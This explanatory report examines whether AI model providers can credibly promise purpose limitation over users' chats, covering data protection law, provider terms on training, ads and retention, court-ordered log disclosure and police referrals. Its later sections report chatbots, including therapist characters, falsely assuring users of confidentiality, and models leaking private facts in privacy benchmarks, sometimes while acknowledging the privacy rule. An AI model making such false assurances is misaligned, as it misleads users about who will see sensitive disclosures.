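# Whether AI assistants can credibly promise purpose limitation over what users tell them

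## What is purpose limitation, and when is a promise of it credible?

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation which collects personal data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. For example, a hospital that takes a patient's phone number to confirm appointments may not pass it to a firm that sells hearing aids. The rule is part of data protection law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and many other places. It matters a good deal for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because people tell them things they would tell few strangers, such as their symptoms, their debts or a quarrel with a manager. The company that runs the assistant, its provider, then holds this information, and the user must rely mostly on the provider's promise about how it will be used.

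### From a 1973 committee to the GDPR

*Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* contains an early and clear statement of purpose limitation. An advisory committee delivered the report to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1973, when government agencies were moving their files onto computers. One member was Joseph Weizenbaum, who a few years earlier had written ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot. The committee proposed a code of five principles, one of which was that a person must have some way to stop information he gave for one purpose from being used for another without his consent. It wanted criminal penalties and civil remedies for breaches, and a law to protect statistical and research records from compulsory disclosure in identifiable form.

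The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, made the idea international when it adopted its *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* on 23 September 1980. Under the guidelines, an organisation must name its purposes by the time it collects the data, and must then keep to those purposes or to others "not incompatible" with them. A new use can therefore differ from the original purpose as long as it does not conflict with it. The guidelines also allow any other use if the person consents or the law authorises it, and the OECD (2013) kept both exceptions in its revised text.

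The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has much the same structure. Article 5(1)(b), in the Carter Center's copy, requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in an incompatible manner. Further processing for public archives, research or statistics does not count as incompatible, given certain safeguards. This exception matters to any provider that promises to use chats "in aggregate only", because a provider that counts how many people ask about a drug does not have to show that counting is compatible with answering their questions.

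For other new uses, Article 6(4) lists what an organisation must weigh if it has neither fresh consent nor a specific law behind it. The Luxembourg regulator, the CNPD, sets out the factors:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, in particular the relationship between the person and the organisation
- the nature of the data, with health and criminal records as the sensitive cases
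- the possible consequences for the person
- the safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

The law assigns no weights to these factors. Most of them go back to the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). The Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection regulators, objected to a draft paragraph that would have let a company make an incompatible use lawful by finding a new legal ground for it. Legislators replaced that paragraph with a list close to the Working Party's.

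British law moved away from the EU text in 2025, when Parliament added Article 8A to the UK version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Article 8A keeps the compatibility factors but also lists uses that automatically count as compatible, including statistics, research and anything a law authorises for certain public objectives. The rules are stricter if the organisation first collected the data by consent. *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the reform gives organisations "significantly more latitude" to reuse personal data for AI training.

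### Is "developing a model" a purpose?

Purpose limitation depends on someone being able to say what the purpose is. The Working Party thought phrases such as "improving users' experience" or "future research" were usually too vague without more detail, and AI developers tend to need purposes about that broad. In its *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a consultation opened in February 2024, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, argued that a developer whose stated purpose is "developing a generative AI model" will struggle to explain which processing that covers or why it needs particular kinds of personal data. Such a developer will also find it hard to rely on "legitimate interests", the legal ground that permits use without consent when the organisation's interest outweighs the person's.

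The ICO also treated building a model and building an application on top of it as separate purposes, each of which needs its own justification. It said that a developer reusing a training set for a second model must check again that the new use is compatible with the original purpose, mainly by considering what the people in the data could reasonably have expected when the processing began.

Purpose limitation is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model because the model has no narrow intended use. The same model can draft contracts, answer customers' emails or suggest names for a dog, so an honest statement of its purpose at the start would have to cover anything people ask for. The ICO answered that the developer can at least consider what kinds of deployment the model could lead to and what the model will be able to do.

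*Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle* summarises the 46 responses the ICO received. Developers and some law firms said it is hard to state an explicit purpose at the development stage because a model's uses are open-ended. Civil society groups and the creative industries argued that, for the same reason, "developing a model" is too broad a purpose. Most respondents agreed that fine-tuning, further training for a particular task, fits the rule more easily. Trade bodies objected that development and deployment run in a cycle, so a hard line between them is artificial. This objection is strongest for assistants, since today's chats can become training data for the next model, but that reuse is exactly what purpose limitation exists to control.

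The ICO reported that 12 respondents, or 75%, agreed with its overall analysis. That percentage covers only the 16 who answered by survey, and the 12 are about a quarter of all 46 respondents. The ICO kept its position. All sides had asked for an example of a purpose specific enough to comply, but the ICO left that for later guidance.

The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, may not publish its code of practice on AI for some time. It was still preparing the code in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). In October, Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and five others had changed how they handle personal data or committed to doing so. The ICO also said that current training practices still make it hard for developers to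 comply with the law.

EU member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026 that would add rules on AI to the GDPR. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a new article would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. The proposal is not law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027. The privacy group noyb wrote of "massive loopholes for AI" in *AI* (2026). But a legal ground for training would not by itself make training a compatible use. The Working Party treated a legal ground and a specified purpose as separate requirements, and an organisation must meet both.

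### One question about a medicine

Suppose a woman asks an assistant, "I take lithium. Can I use ibuprofen for a sore knee?" She has good reason to ask, because ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to a dangerous level. But lithium is mainly used to treat bipolar disorder, so her question also suggests a psychiatric diagnosis to anyone who reads it next to her name.

The app sends the user's message to the provider's servers, usually with the earlier conversation and some instructions the user does not see. There the model, essentially a very large file of numbers that turns text into more text, computes a reply. Computing a reply does not change the model and leaves nothing stored in it, so any lasting record is in the software and databases around it.

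Much of the exchange may be kept. Her chat history holds a copy so that she can reread the answer, and server logs may record her account, the time and her network address. An automatic filter may scan the message for signs of danger and could flag it, because questions about overdoses look similar. An employee may then read the exchange. If the assistant has a memory feature, it may save a note, "takes lithium", and insert it into later conversations, including one about a job application. Analysts may count her question among thousands on drug interactions. Developers may add the exchange to the training data for the next model. An advertising system may use it to choose which ads to show her. That use is close enough to practice that the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) has a section on advertising in AI chatbots. At several of these points the provider may rely on subcontractors, such as the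 firm that rents it servers or the agency that supplies reviewers.

She typed the question to get an answer, and the further a use is from that purpose, the more justification it needs. Training is the hard case. Its link to her purpose is loose, because she wanted advice and the provider wants a better product. She does have an account, and the ICO thinks such a direct relationship makes the compatibility assessment easier. But the data concern health, where the GDPR is strictest, and Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of the law's conditions for using such sensitive data fits model development neatly. Training probably won't affect her unless a later model repeats her words. A careful regulator could decide either way, depending mainly on the safeguards. Using her data for advertising looks worse on nearly every factor.

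If she asks the same question through a pharmacy chain's chatbot built on the provider's model, she reads the pharmacy's privacy notice, if she reads any, while her words go to a company she may never have heard of. The ICO's consultation describes this arrangement alongside two others, in which one organisation builds both the model and the application, or the developer builds the application to a client's instructions. The arrangement affects what each party can promise. Here, the pharmacy can promise only what its contract with the provider secures, and the provider can promise nothing about the pharmacy's customer database. The model is in no position to promise anything, because even if it generates the text "I won't share this with anyone", it has no control over the logs.

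### Personal, de-identified and aggregate data

Promises about chats depend heavily on the form the data take. Personal data are any information about a person whom someone can identify, by name or otherwise, such as the woman's message with her account attached. De-identified data are individual records with names and other direct identifiers removed. Her message without the account is still one person's record, and if she had mentioned that she hurt the knee playing the organ at a particular church, a neighbour could work out who wrote it. Aggregate data describe many people at once, as in "drug interactions made up 3% of health questions last month".

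Under EU law, data without a name attached are still personal if they can be used to identify someone. The European Commission proposed to loosen this rule. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, data would not necessarily have been personal under the proposal even where someone could use them to identify an individual. The member states rejected the change. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

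True aggregates are attractive because data protection law, including purpose limitation, does not apply to them. But the provider first has to process individual messages to produce the total, and the law still applies to that step. Whether a total or summary hides everyone in it is also a question of fact, and calling it "aggregate" is not enough to establish that it does.

### Four common promises

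Providers rarely promise purpose limitation explicitly. They make narrower promises, mostly of four kinds: not to train on users' chats, to use them only in aggregate, to delete them after a set time, and not to sell or share them. The terms differ between companies and between free and business accounts.

A promise not to train on chats does not limit logging, human review or the memory note. Its scope can also depend on what "train" means, since a provider might exclude chats from its main model and still use them to improve the filter that looks for dangerous messages. An aggregate-only promise is that others will see only totals or summaries over many users, so its worth depends on how many users count as "many" and whether "others" includes the provider's own staff. Deletion after thirty days covers the chat but may not cover backups, flagged messages, the saved note about lithium, or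 a model that has already learned from the text. A promise that data is "not sold or shared" usually permits sharing with subcontractors, because they work on the provider's behalf.

These promises cover less than the underlying rule does. Suppose a provider shows the woman an advert for a mood-tracking app because she mentioned lithium. The provider did not train on her message, gave the advertiser only the campaign's totals, and deleted the chat on day thirty. No one outside the company bought or saw it. The provider has kept all four promises, but it has still used a medical question for something she did not ask for and probably would not have expected.

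### What makes a promise credible

The Working Party warned against always trusting a company's stated purpose as its real one, since the two may differ. Most processing of a chat happens on machines the user will never see, and a dishonest provider can publish the same promise as an honest one. The credibility of a promise therefore depends on what an outsider has reason to believe. Three tests can help assess this, and they apply equally to companies with good and bad reputations.

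Outsiders can only partly check such a promise. Users can see whether an assistant shows adverts, but not whether their messages went into a training set. The ICO says it is monitoring whether the ten developers deliver on their commitments. That is more than users can do, but it does not prove that the developers are keeping their promises.

A promise is more credible if breaking it would be costly. Let G be what a provider would gain by misusing the data, L what it would lose if caught (fines, lawsuits, departing customers) and p the chance that anyone catches it. A provider that thought only of money would keep its word when p × L is greater than G. If misuse is worth €10 million and exposure would cost €500 million, the break-even chance of discovery is 2%. Real companies also have other reasons to keep their word. Employees might refuse to misuse the data or might tell the press, and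 the possibility of a leak raises p. But when p is close to zero because no one can check the promise, even a heavy penalty adds little credibility.

The credibility of a promise depends partly on whether it would survive a change of circumstances. The provider may rewrite its terms, another company may buy it, or a court may order it to hand over chats. Purpose limitation gives less protection here than people might suppose. The OECD's rule has included an exception for "the authority of law" since 1980, and the UK's Article 8A treats some legally authorised uses as compatible with the original purpose. A provider that hands over the lithium question under a valid order may therefore have complied fully with the rule. The American committee of 1973 recognised this problem and asked for a statute to shield research and statistical records. Where no such statute exists, the dependable protection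 is for the provider to have no readable copy of the message, either because it has actually deleted it or because it could never read it.

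## What do AI providers promise about chats, and what can override the promise?

Providers of the best-known consumer assistants have a readable copy of each chat, so users depend on what the providers' terms allow. Two academic studies compare these terms. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues) covers 28 documents from six US developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) covers the policies, help pages and settings screens of five assistants, examined in February 2026. Both studies describe what companies publish, which may differ from what their systems do.

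### Training, human review and deletion

All the providers in both studies train on consumer chats by default or reserve the right to. Amazon's privacy policy does not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice inside its chatbot, Nova. Christakis could not work out from DeepSeek's public documents how a user would opt out. The table gives his findings as of 23 February 2026.

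| Assistant | Training on consumer chats | Keeping reviewed or flagged chats | Ads in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On by default | No separate period published | US test on the Free and Go plans |
| Gemini (Google) | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats, even after the user deletes them | None |
| Claude (Anthropic) | On by default since September 2025 | Up to 2 years for flagged chats, 7 years for their safety scores | None |
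| Grok (xAI) | On by default | No separate period published | None |
| DeepSeek | Policy allows it; default unclear | No clear period | None disclosed |

Opting out of training covers less than most people would assume. ChatGPT users opt out by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", a label that King and colleagues criticise as an appeal to guilt. Opting out leaves the user's chat history intact. But if she later clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, for example one about lithium, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. xAI has the same rule, which it explains on a help page but not on the screen where users opt out. Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its safety filters to improve those filters, whatever the user's setting.

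Gemini users can't stop Google from using their chats to improve its models without also losing the ability to return to earlier conversations, because one setting, "Keep Activity", controls both. The setting also isn't labelled as a training control. This may explain why King and colleagues list an opt-out for Google in a table but write in the text that Google offers no clear way to opt out.

All five companies in Christakis's study also allow human reviewers to read chats, for purposes that include safety, quality and customer support. Only Google shows users a blunt warning not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google and Anthropic detach a chat from the user's account before review, which helps, but the text itself may still identify someone. King and colleagues cite reporting in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying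 details. The reporters identified at least one person from chats the workers had shared with them. Users generally cannot find out whether anyone has read a particular conversation.

Deletion has exceptions too. Under the 18 May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company keeps chats until the user deletes them and then removes them from its systems within 30 days, though it may keep them longer for security, safety or legal reasons. If the user allows training, OpenAI may also de-identify a chat and separate it from the account, and it doesn't remove that chat when the user later deletes the original. Deleting the lithium question therefore may not delete the copy set aside for the next model. Christakis considers Anthropic's terms better on this point, because a user's deletion overrides the five years for which the company may otherwise keep chats for training. However,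 Anthropic could keep a chat flagged by a safety filter for two years, and the chat's safety score, a number without the text, for seven.

All five providers say in some form that they do not sell users' data. Christakis considers these commitments genuine, but users can't tell which of a provider's subcontractors see the words of a chat and which see only statistics. Some of the data moves between products in the same corporate group. Google warns in its documentation for apps connected to Gemini that the shared data may concern health or religion, and a separate service that receives such data may use it under its own policy.

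### Business and API accounts

Companies that pay for an assistant usually get more protective terms than individuals do. King and colleagues found that developers typically don't train on business customers' data unless the customer opts in. They describe this as a two-tier system in which organisations get by default a protection that consumers must ask for or cannot get. OpenAI's US privacy policy does not cover content that the company processes for business customers, including users of its API, which lets other firms build its models into their own products. Each customer's contract governs that content instead.

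A woman who asks about lithium through a pharmacy's chatbot therefore can't learn from OpenAI's public policy how her question is protected.

Business terms mainly protect the business. If an employee asks the same question from a work account, it is better protected from advertisers and probably from use in training, but OpenAI lets the account's administrators read what she types. Many people would rather have a stranger at OpenAI read their question about a psychiatric drug than have their manager read it. If the employee opens a personal account with her work email address, OpenAI may tell her employer that the account exists.

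### Anthropic and Meta change their terms

Until September 2025 Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user agreed or submitted feedback. Christakis describes this policy as a significant selling point with people who cared about privacy. In August 2025 the company announced that it would train on chats from its free and paid consumer plans unless users turned the setting off. Existing users had until 28 September to accept the new terms and make a choice, and new users choose when they sign up. If users left the setting on, Anthropic could keep their chats for five years, up from 30 days.

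According to Christakis, the change also affected old chats that users reopened after accepting the new terms, because the current training setting then applies to them. A person who described an illness in 2024, when the company did not train on such chats by default, could have made that description available for training by adding one line in 2026. Anthropic openly asked users about training, and Christakis counts its opt-out among the more visible ones. Still, people who had picked Claude because of the old policy had to opt out to keep it.

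Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced on 1 October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see. Its example was someone who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects to target ads. People could opt out only by not using the assistant. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

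King and colleagues had already warned that sharing an assistant's stored memories across product boundaries might violate purpose limitation. When they read Meta's policies, the company was training its models on public material such as posts and photos, though not private messages, and it gave no clear way to keep chats out of training. The ads go further than training in one respect, because they affect the particular person who typed the words. Meta's list of excluded subjects covers the worst cases only if its software can recognise them. For example, a question about taking ibuprofen for a sore knee can reveal a mental health condition if it also mentions lithium.

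### ChatGPT's advertising terms

OpenAI's terms have changed the most, and they are the best test of a promise to give advertisers only aggregate data. In May 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort". The company announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026 and on 9 February began showing ads to adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, its announcement of the test, OpenAI promised that advertisers would get only aggregate information, such as the number of views or clicks, and would have no access to chats, memories or personal details.

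This limits what leaves OpenAI but barely addresses how OpenAI uses chats internally. In the test, the company matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her earlier reactions to ads. Christakis found that personalisation was on by default, so a user who did nothing would see ads based partly on her older conversations. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* lists "past chats and memory" among the signals the company uses from February 2026 on, and gives no cut-off date for the chats. People typed some of those chats before OpenAI announced any advertising. Under European rules, choosing ads would be a new purpose for them.

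OpenAI does not place ads next to conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, so the woman who asked about lithium should see no ad beside the answer. It also shows no ads in Temporary Chats and lets users turn personalisation off. People on the Free plan can refuse all ads in exchange for fewer messages and tools. In February Christakis noted that the rule on sensitive topics was about placement, and that he could find no clear commitment to keep sensitive chats out of profiling in general. OpenAI's US policy of May 2026 partly addresses this by stating that the company does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about the user.

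On 30 April 2026 OpenAI revised its US policy, and PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising, compared it with the company's earlier statements. OpenAI may now receive information from advertisers and other data partners, such as what a person has bought, to measure and improve its ads. It also now shares limited data with marketing partners to advertise its own products on other companies' sites and apps. Both provisions are still in the 18 May version.

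Purchase data helps advertisers learn whether their ads lead to sales. A shoe shop that knows only that 10,000 people saw its ad and 200 clicked can't tell whether the ad sold any shoes. If the shop sends OpenAI a list of its customers' purchases, OpenAI can match the buyers to the people who saw the ad and report the total number of sales. The shop receives only a total, so the promise to users holds, but OpenAI now has a person's purchases as well as their chats. Even the total may not be harmless, since a very small campaign may have only one buyer.

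OpenAI may also send marketing data to partners such as social networks. On a separate help page, it lists a cookie ID, an IP address, or a hashed email address or phone number. Hashing turns the address or number into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. OpenAI describes these identifiers as not revealing a person's real identity. But the same address always produces the same string, and OpenAI sends it so that a social network that already has the address can hash its own copy and find the match. OpenAI may also pass on facts such as whether the person has signed up for the free version of ChatGPT. It does not share conversations or uploaded files with these partners, and users can opt out.

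PPC Land concluded that OpenAI had kept the letter of two promises, never to sell users' data and to keep conversations private from advertisers. That seems right, but OpenAI dropped a third commitment. In February, Christakis reported OpenAI's statement that it did not sell personal data or "share" it for cross-context behavioural advertising, the term in some US state laws for targeting ads with data collected elsewhere. Under the new policy, the company still says it doesn't sell data, but that it may share limited data for this kind of advertising unless the user opts out. The change took less than ten weeks, and someone relying on the phrase "we don't sell your data" would not have noticed it.

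Europeans got different terms. By June, OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* stated that the company used data from advertisers, including purchases, to help show more relevant ads and measure them. In late August OpenAI added detailed rules on advertising. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, personalised ads, which can draw on earlier chats, require consent. For generic ads, OpenAI relies on legitimate interest and uses the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the device type. Pogorelec (2026) described the same approach that month in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. In October the company's help page stated that personalised ads were not yet available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

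So personalisation in the same product was opt-in in one place and on by default in another. European law gives companies a reason for the difference. Christakis points out that the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health data, even with the user's consent.

OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly, and PPC Land reports an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. On its help page, OpenAI says that it "may explore additional measurement insights over time" for advertisers while continuing to protect privacy. The promise that advertisers get only views and clicks therefore describes the current product, which OpenAI has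 said may change.

Other providers have also left themselves room to change their policies. Anthropic advertised Claude as ad-free during the 2026 Super Bowl, but wrote in the accompanying blog post that it would be transparent about its reasons if it had to revisit the policy. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google had "no plans whatsoever" for ads in Gemini, which does not rule out ads later. X, the social network that shares Grok with xAI, revised its terms the same month to claim a licence to use people's prompts and the answers "for any purpose". Christakis thinks the licence appears to undercut the training opt-out that X still offers. OpenAI's US policy commits it to publishing a new version and an effective date when the terms change, and to giving other notice only where the law requires it.

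### The copyright case and 108 million chats

A provider may also be unable to keep its promise even if it wants to. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how people used it and how often it reproduced their work. They argued that users who had asked ChatGPT for paywalled articles were especially likely to delete those chats.

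On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted and chats that privacy laws might have required the company to erase. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its commitments to users and that the newspapers suing it were speculating about what the deleted chats contained. District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand in June. Wang also refused a ChatGPT user's request to intervene.

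OpenAI had told its users that it removed deleted chats within 30 days. For more than four months, a court order required it to keep them. This broke no promise, because OpenAI's terms made an exception for legal obligations. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. Under a ZDR agreement, the provider does not store prompts or answers after it has served the request, so OpenAI had no copies to preserve.

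The court ordered OpenAI to hand over chats as well as preserve them. The news organisations had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. It then proposed to search the sample itself and turn over only the chats related to the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample in de-identified form. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026.

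OpenAI's main objection was that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. By that argument, millions of people would have their private conversations exposed for nothing. The court took a wider view of relevance. OpenAI's defence was fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some unlicensed copying. Fair use depends partly on what people generally do with the product, so even chats that never mention a newspaper are evidence.

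OpenAI also argued that the court should have chosen the option that intruded least on users, but Stein found no rule that required this. OpenAI cited an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, in which an appeals court had told a judge to weigh the privacy of the people on the recordings more carefully. Stein answered that ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, and that nobody disputed OpenAI's right to hold the logs. This answer makes sense in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other its evidence. But it means Stein considered users' privacy interest weaker partly because they had chosen to share their words with OpenAI, and purpose limitation is meant to protect people who tell a company something for one reason.

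The judges accepted that users had a privacy interest and relied on three safeguards. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, OpenAI would remove identifying details before handing anything over, and a protective order limited who could see the logs and what they could use them for.

Sampling lowers the chance that any one user's chat is included, but does nothing for the people whose chats are. De-identification protects those people only to the extent that their own words don't identify them. The protective order comes closest to purpose limitation, because it limits the lawyers to one use and a judge can punish them for breaking it. Few consumers have a similarly enforceable promise from their provider. But the users had no part in negotiating the order, and most will never learn whether their chats were in the sample.

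In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. That brings the total to 108 million, close to the number the news organisations first requested.

### Police warrants and safety referrals

Police and other authorities can also demand chats. OpenAI's US policy allows it to give personal data to government authorities when the law requires it, and for other reasons, such as preventing fraud or protecting the public. One clause allows disclosure when OpenAI determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has violated the law or its terms. Possible recipients include "industry peers". The policy is a much weaker promise than a commitment to disclose chats only under a court order.

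Forbes reported in October 2025 on what it described as the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's prompts. Department of Homeland Security investigators were looking for the administrator of child-abuse sites on the dark web. The suspect told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts, which were harmless, including one about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The government then ordered OpenAI to provide details of the account behind the prompts, including other conversations and payment information, and the company supplied data. By then the agents had other clues to his identity.

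The method used in that case could be applied to anyone, though few people would object to the warrant's aim. The investigators started with the text of a prompt and asked who had written it. Such a request works only if the provider can search its stored chats by content and link the result to an account. Removing the name from copies used for research doesn't prevent this if the original is still in the user's history.

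OpenAI also contacts the police on its own initiative. In August 2025 it said that when users appear to be planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who may tell the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

A case in Canada soon tested the threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user's account over violent content but decided the chats did not justify contacting the police. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI then gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police information about the account. After the Wall Street Journal reported that staff had debated warning the police before the shooting, the company told the Canadian government that it had made its referral criteria more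 flexible. OpenAI thus changed how it uses people's chats under strong public pressure, for a reason most people would accept.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026). It gave no earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the new criteria made. With 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT each week, 200 referrals is about one for every six million users, so the risk of a referral is tiny for most people. But a reviewer has to read a conversation before deciding whether to refer it, and OpenAI's figure leaves out the conversations that reviewers read but did not refer, which are the ones most likely to include a question about how much lithium is dangerous.

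## Can the assistant itself keep information to one purpose?

Few users will compare providers' terms clause by clause. It is easier to ask the assistant, "Will you keep this between us?", and the model may well answer yes. That answer is weak evidence of how the information will be used, because the model generates it from patterns in its training data and any text the provider gives it. The model has no access to the provider's logs, its contracts with subcontractors or its managers' future decisions.

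An honest provider and a dishonest one can have their assistants give the same assurances, just as they can publish the same promises. If both use the same model, their users will probably get much the same answer. A provider can improve that answer by putting its privacy policy in the model's instructions. The model may then restate the policy correctly, but the user learns only what she could have read herself.

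Some of these assurances are false. Consumer Federation of America's *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint* (2025) concerns therapist chatbots on two services, one of which is Character.AI, a platform where people chat with characters that they or other users create. The chatbots produced claims such as "of course everything you say to me is confidential", though both companies' terms let them use chats for purposes that include marketing. The federation's *No license required* (2026) describes a test of five of Character.AI's most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters. All five falsely claimed that conversations were confidential, according to U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group involved in the testing. A character written to resemble a therapist will produce the things therapists say, but real therapists can promise confidentiality because the law and their profession hold them to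 it.

Mainstream assistants are not reliable on this point either. For *Data retention and AI chatbots* (2025), the VPN company Surfshark ran 30 scripted conversations on ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity, and ended by asking each assistant to forget everything about the user. In some cases the assistant replied that it stored no personal information, which the companies' privacy policies contradict. The same assistant sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Surfshark sells privacy products and the test was small, but anyone can repeat it.

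### Can the assistant's words bind the company?

A small Canadian case suggests that a company may have to pay for what its chatbot tells people. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction in time, but the airline refused.

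In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including chatbots. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages for the overpaid fares.

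The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which applies when a business carelessly makes an untrue statement to someone it owes a duty of care, and that person reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. Someone who confided in an assistant because it had promised secrecy could try the same argument, but would find reliance and loss harder to show.

Providers can point to their notices about AI output to contest a claim of reliance. In August 2025, the Texas Attorney General opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, partly over claims of confidentiality. eWeek's *Meta, Character.AI Accused of Misleading Kids With AI Tools 'Disguised as Therapy'* reports Meta's reply that its chatbots display notices that the answers come from AI. Such a notice does not mention who reads the chats, and on Rivers's reasoning a customer may trust what a company's software says about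 the company's own rules. But Air Canada's contractual defence failed because it never filed the relevant part of its contract, and an AI provider would surely file its terms.

Proving loss is the bigger obstacle. Moffatt's loss was the difference between two fares, but someone whose chat was read by a reviewer may have no loss that a tribunal can measure.

The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, also carries little weight as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Hedley (2024), writing to a mailing list of private lawyers, called it "low-level" and its analysis rather superficial. Even a stronger ruling would only compensate the user afterwards, when the chat might already be in a training set.

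Human staff can create the same problem. *Unresolved Privacy Expectations in Conversational AI Systems* (Di Maio, 2026) describes a researcher who asked a provider's customer service who would read the conversations. The representative said that nobody would without a specific reason, and that the company would notify the user of any access. Months later the researcher found no such commitment in the published terms, and the company's leadership did not reply to a letter about it.

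### Contextual integrity

The model does affect where information goes when it writes to other people, saves to memory or sends data to tools such as a search engine or calendar. Researchers usually judge this by contextual integrity, a theory from Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. Whether a flow fits those norms depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared, such as "in confidence". A patient's blood pressure may go from her to her doctor and on to a specialist, but sending it to her landlord would break the norms, even though the number is no more secret in that case.

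Contextual integrity covers some cases that purpose limitation misses. If a provider's stated purpose is to personalise answers, the provider arguably keeps to that purpose when its assistant mentions the user's illness in a letter to their landlord, but the user would still feel betrayed.

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 survey, respondents on average would not give chatbots access to their email, search history or device in return for better personalisation. Yet 47% had discussed health and wellness with ChatGPT.

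### How well do models respect it?

ConfAIde, an early test, used short scenarios that each contained a secret. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025), a talk by one of the test's creators, reports that GPT-4 leaked confidential information in 22% of the scenarios with several parties. In half of those leaks, the model's output had explicitly acknowledged the privacy requirement, which is another reason to discount a model's assurances. PrivacyLens (2024) moved from questions about secrets to testing agents on tasks such as sending email.

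*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests an assistant with a year of someone's life in its memory, which neither of the other tests did. The researchers, who worked at Meta, generated ten fictional people with about 147 facts each, on subjects such as health, money and legal trouble. They gave a model all of a person's facts and asked it to write a message for one of about 46 purposes, such as applying for a loan. For each purpose, some facts were necessary and others were inappropriate. A second model then checked which facts the message revealed.

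GPT-5 revealed 25.1% of the facts that it should have withheld in at least one setting, and included 56.6% of the necessary ones. GPT-4o leaked less (14.8%) but also included fewer of the necessary facts (44.0%). Qwen-3 32B, an open-weight model, leaked 69.1%. In one message to a company's HR department, a model included the user's divorce case number.

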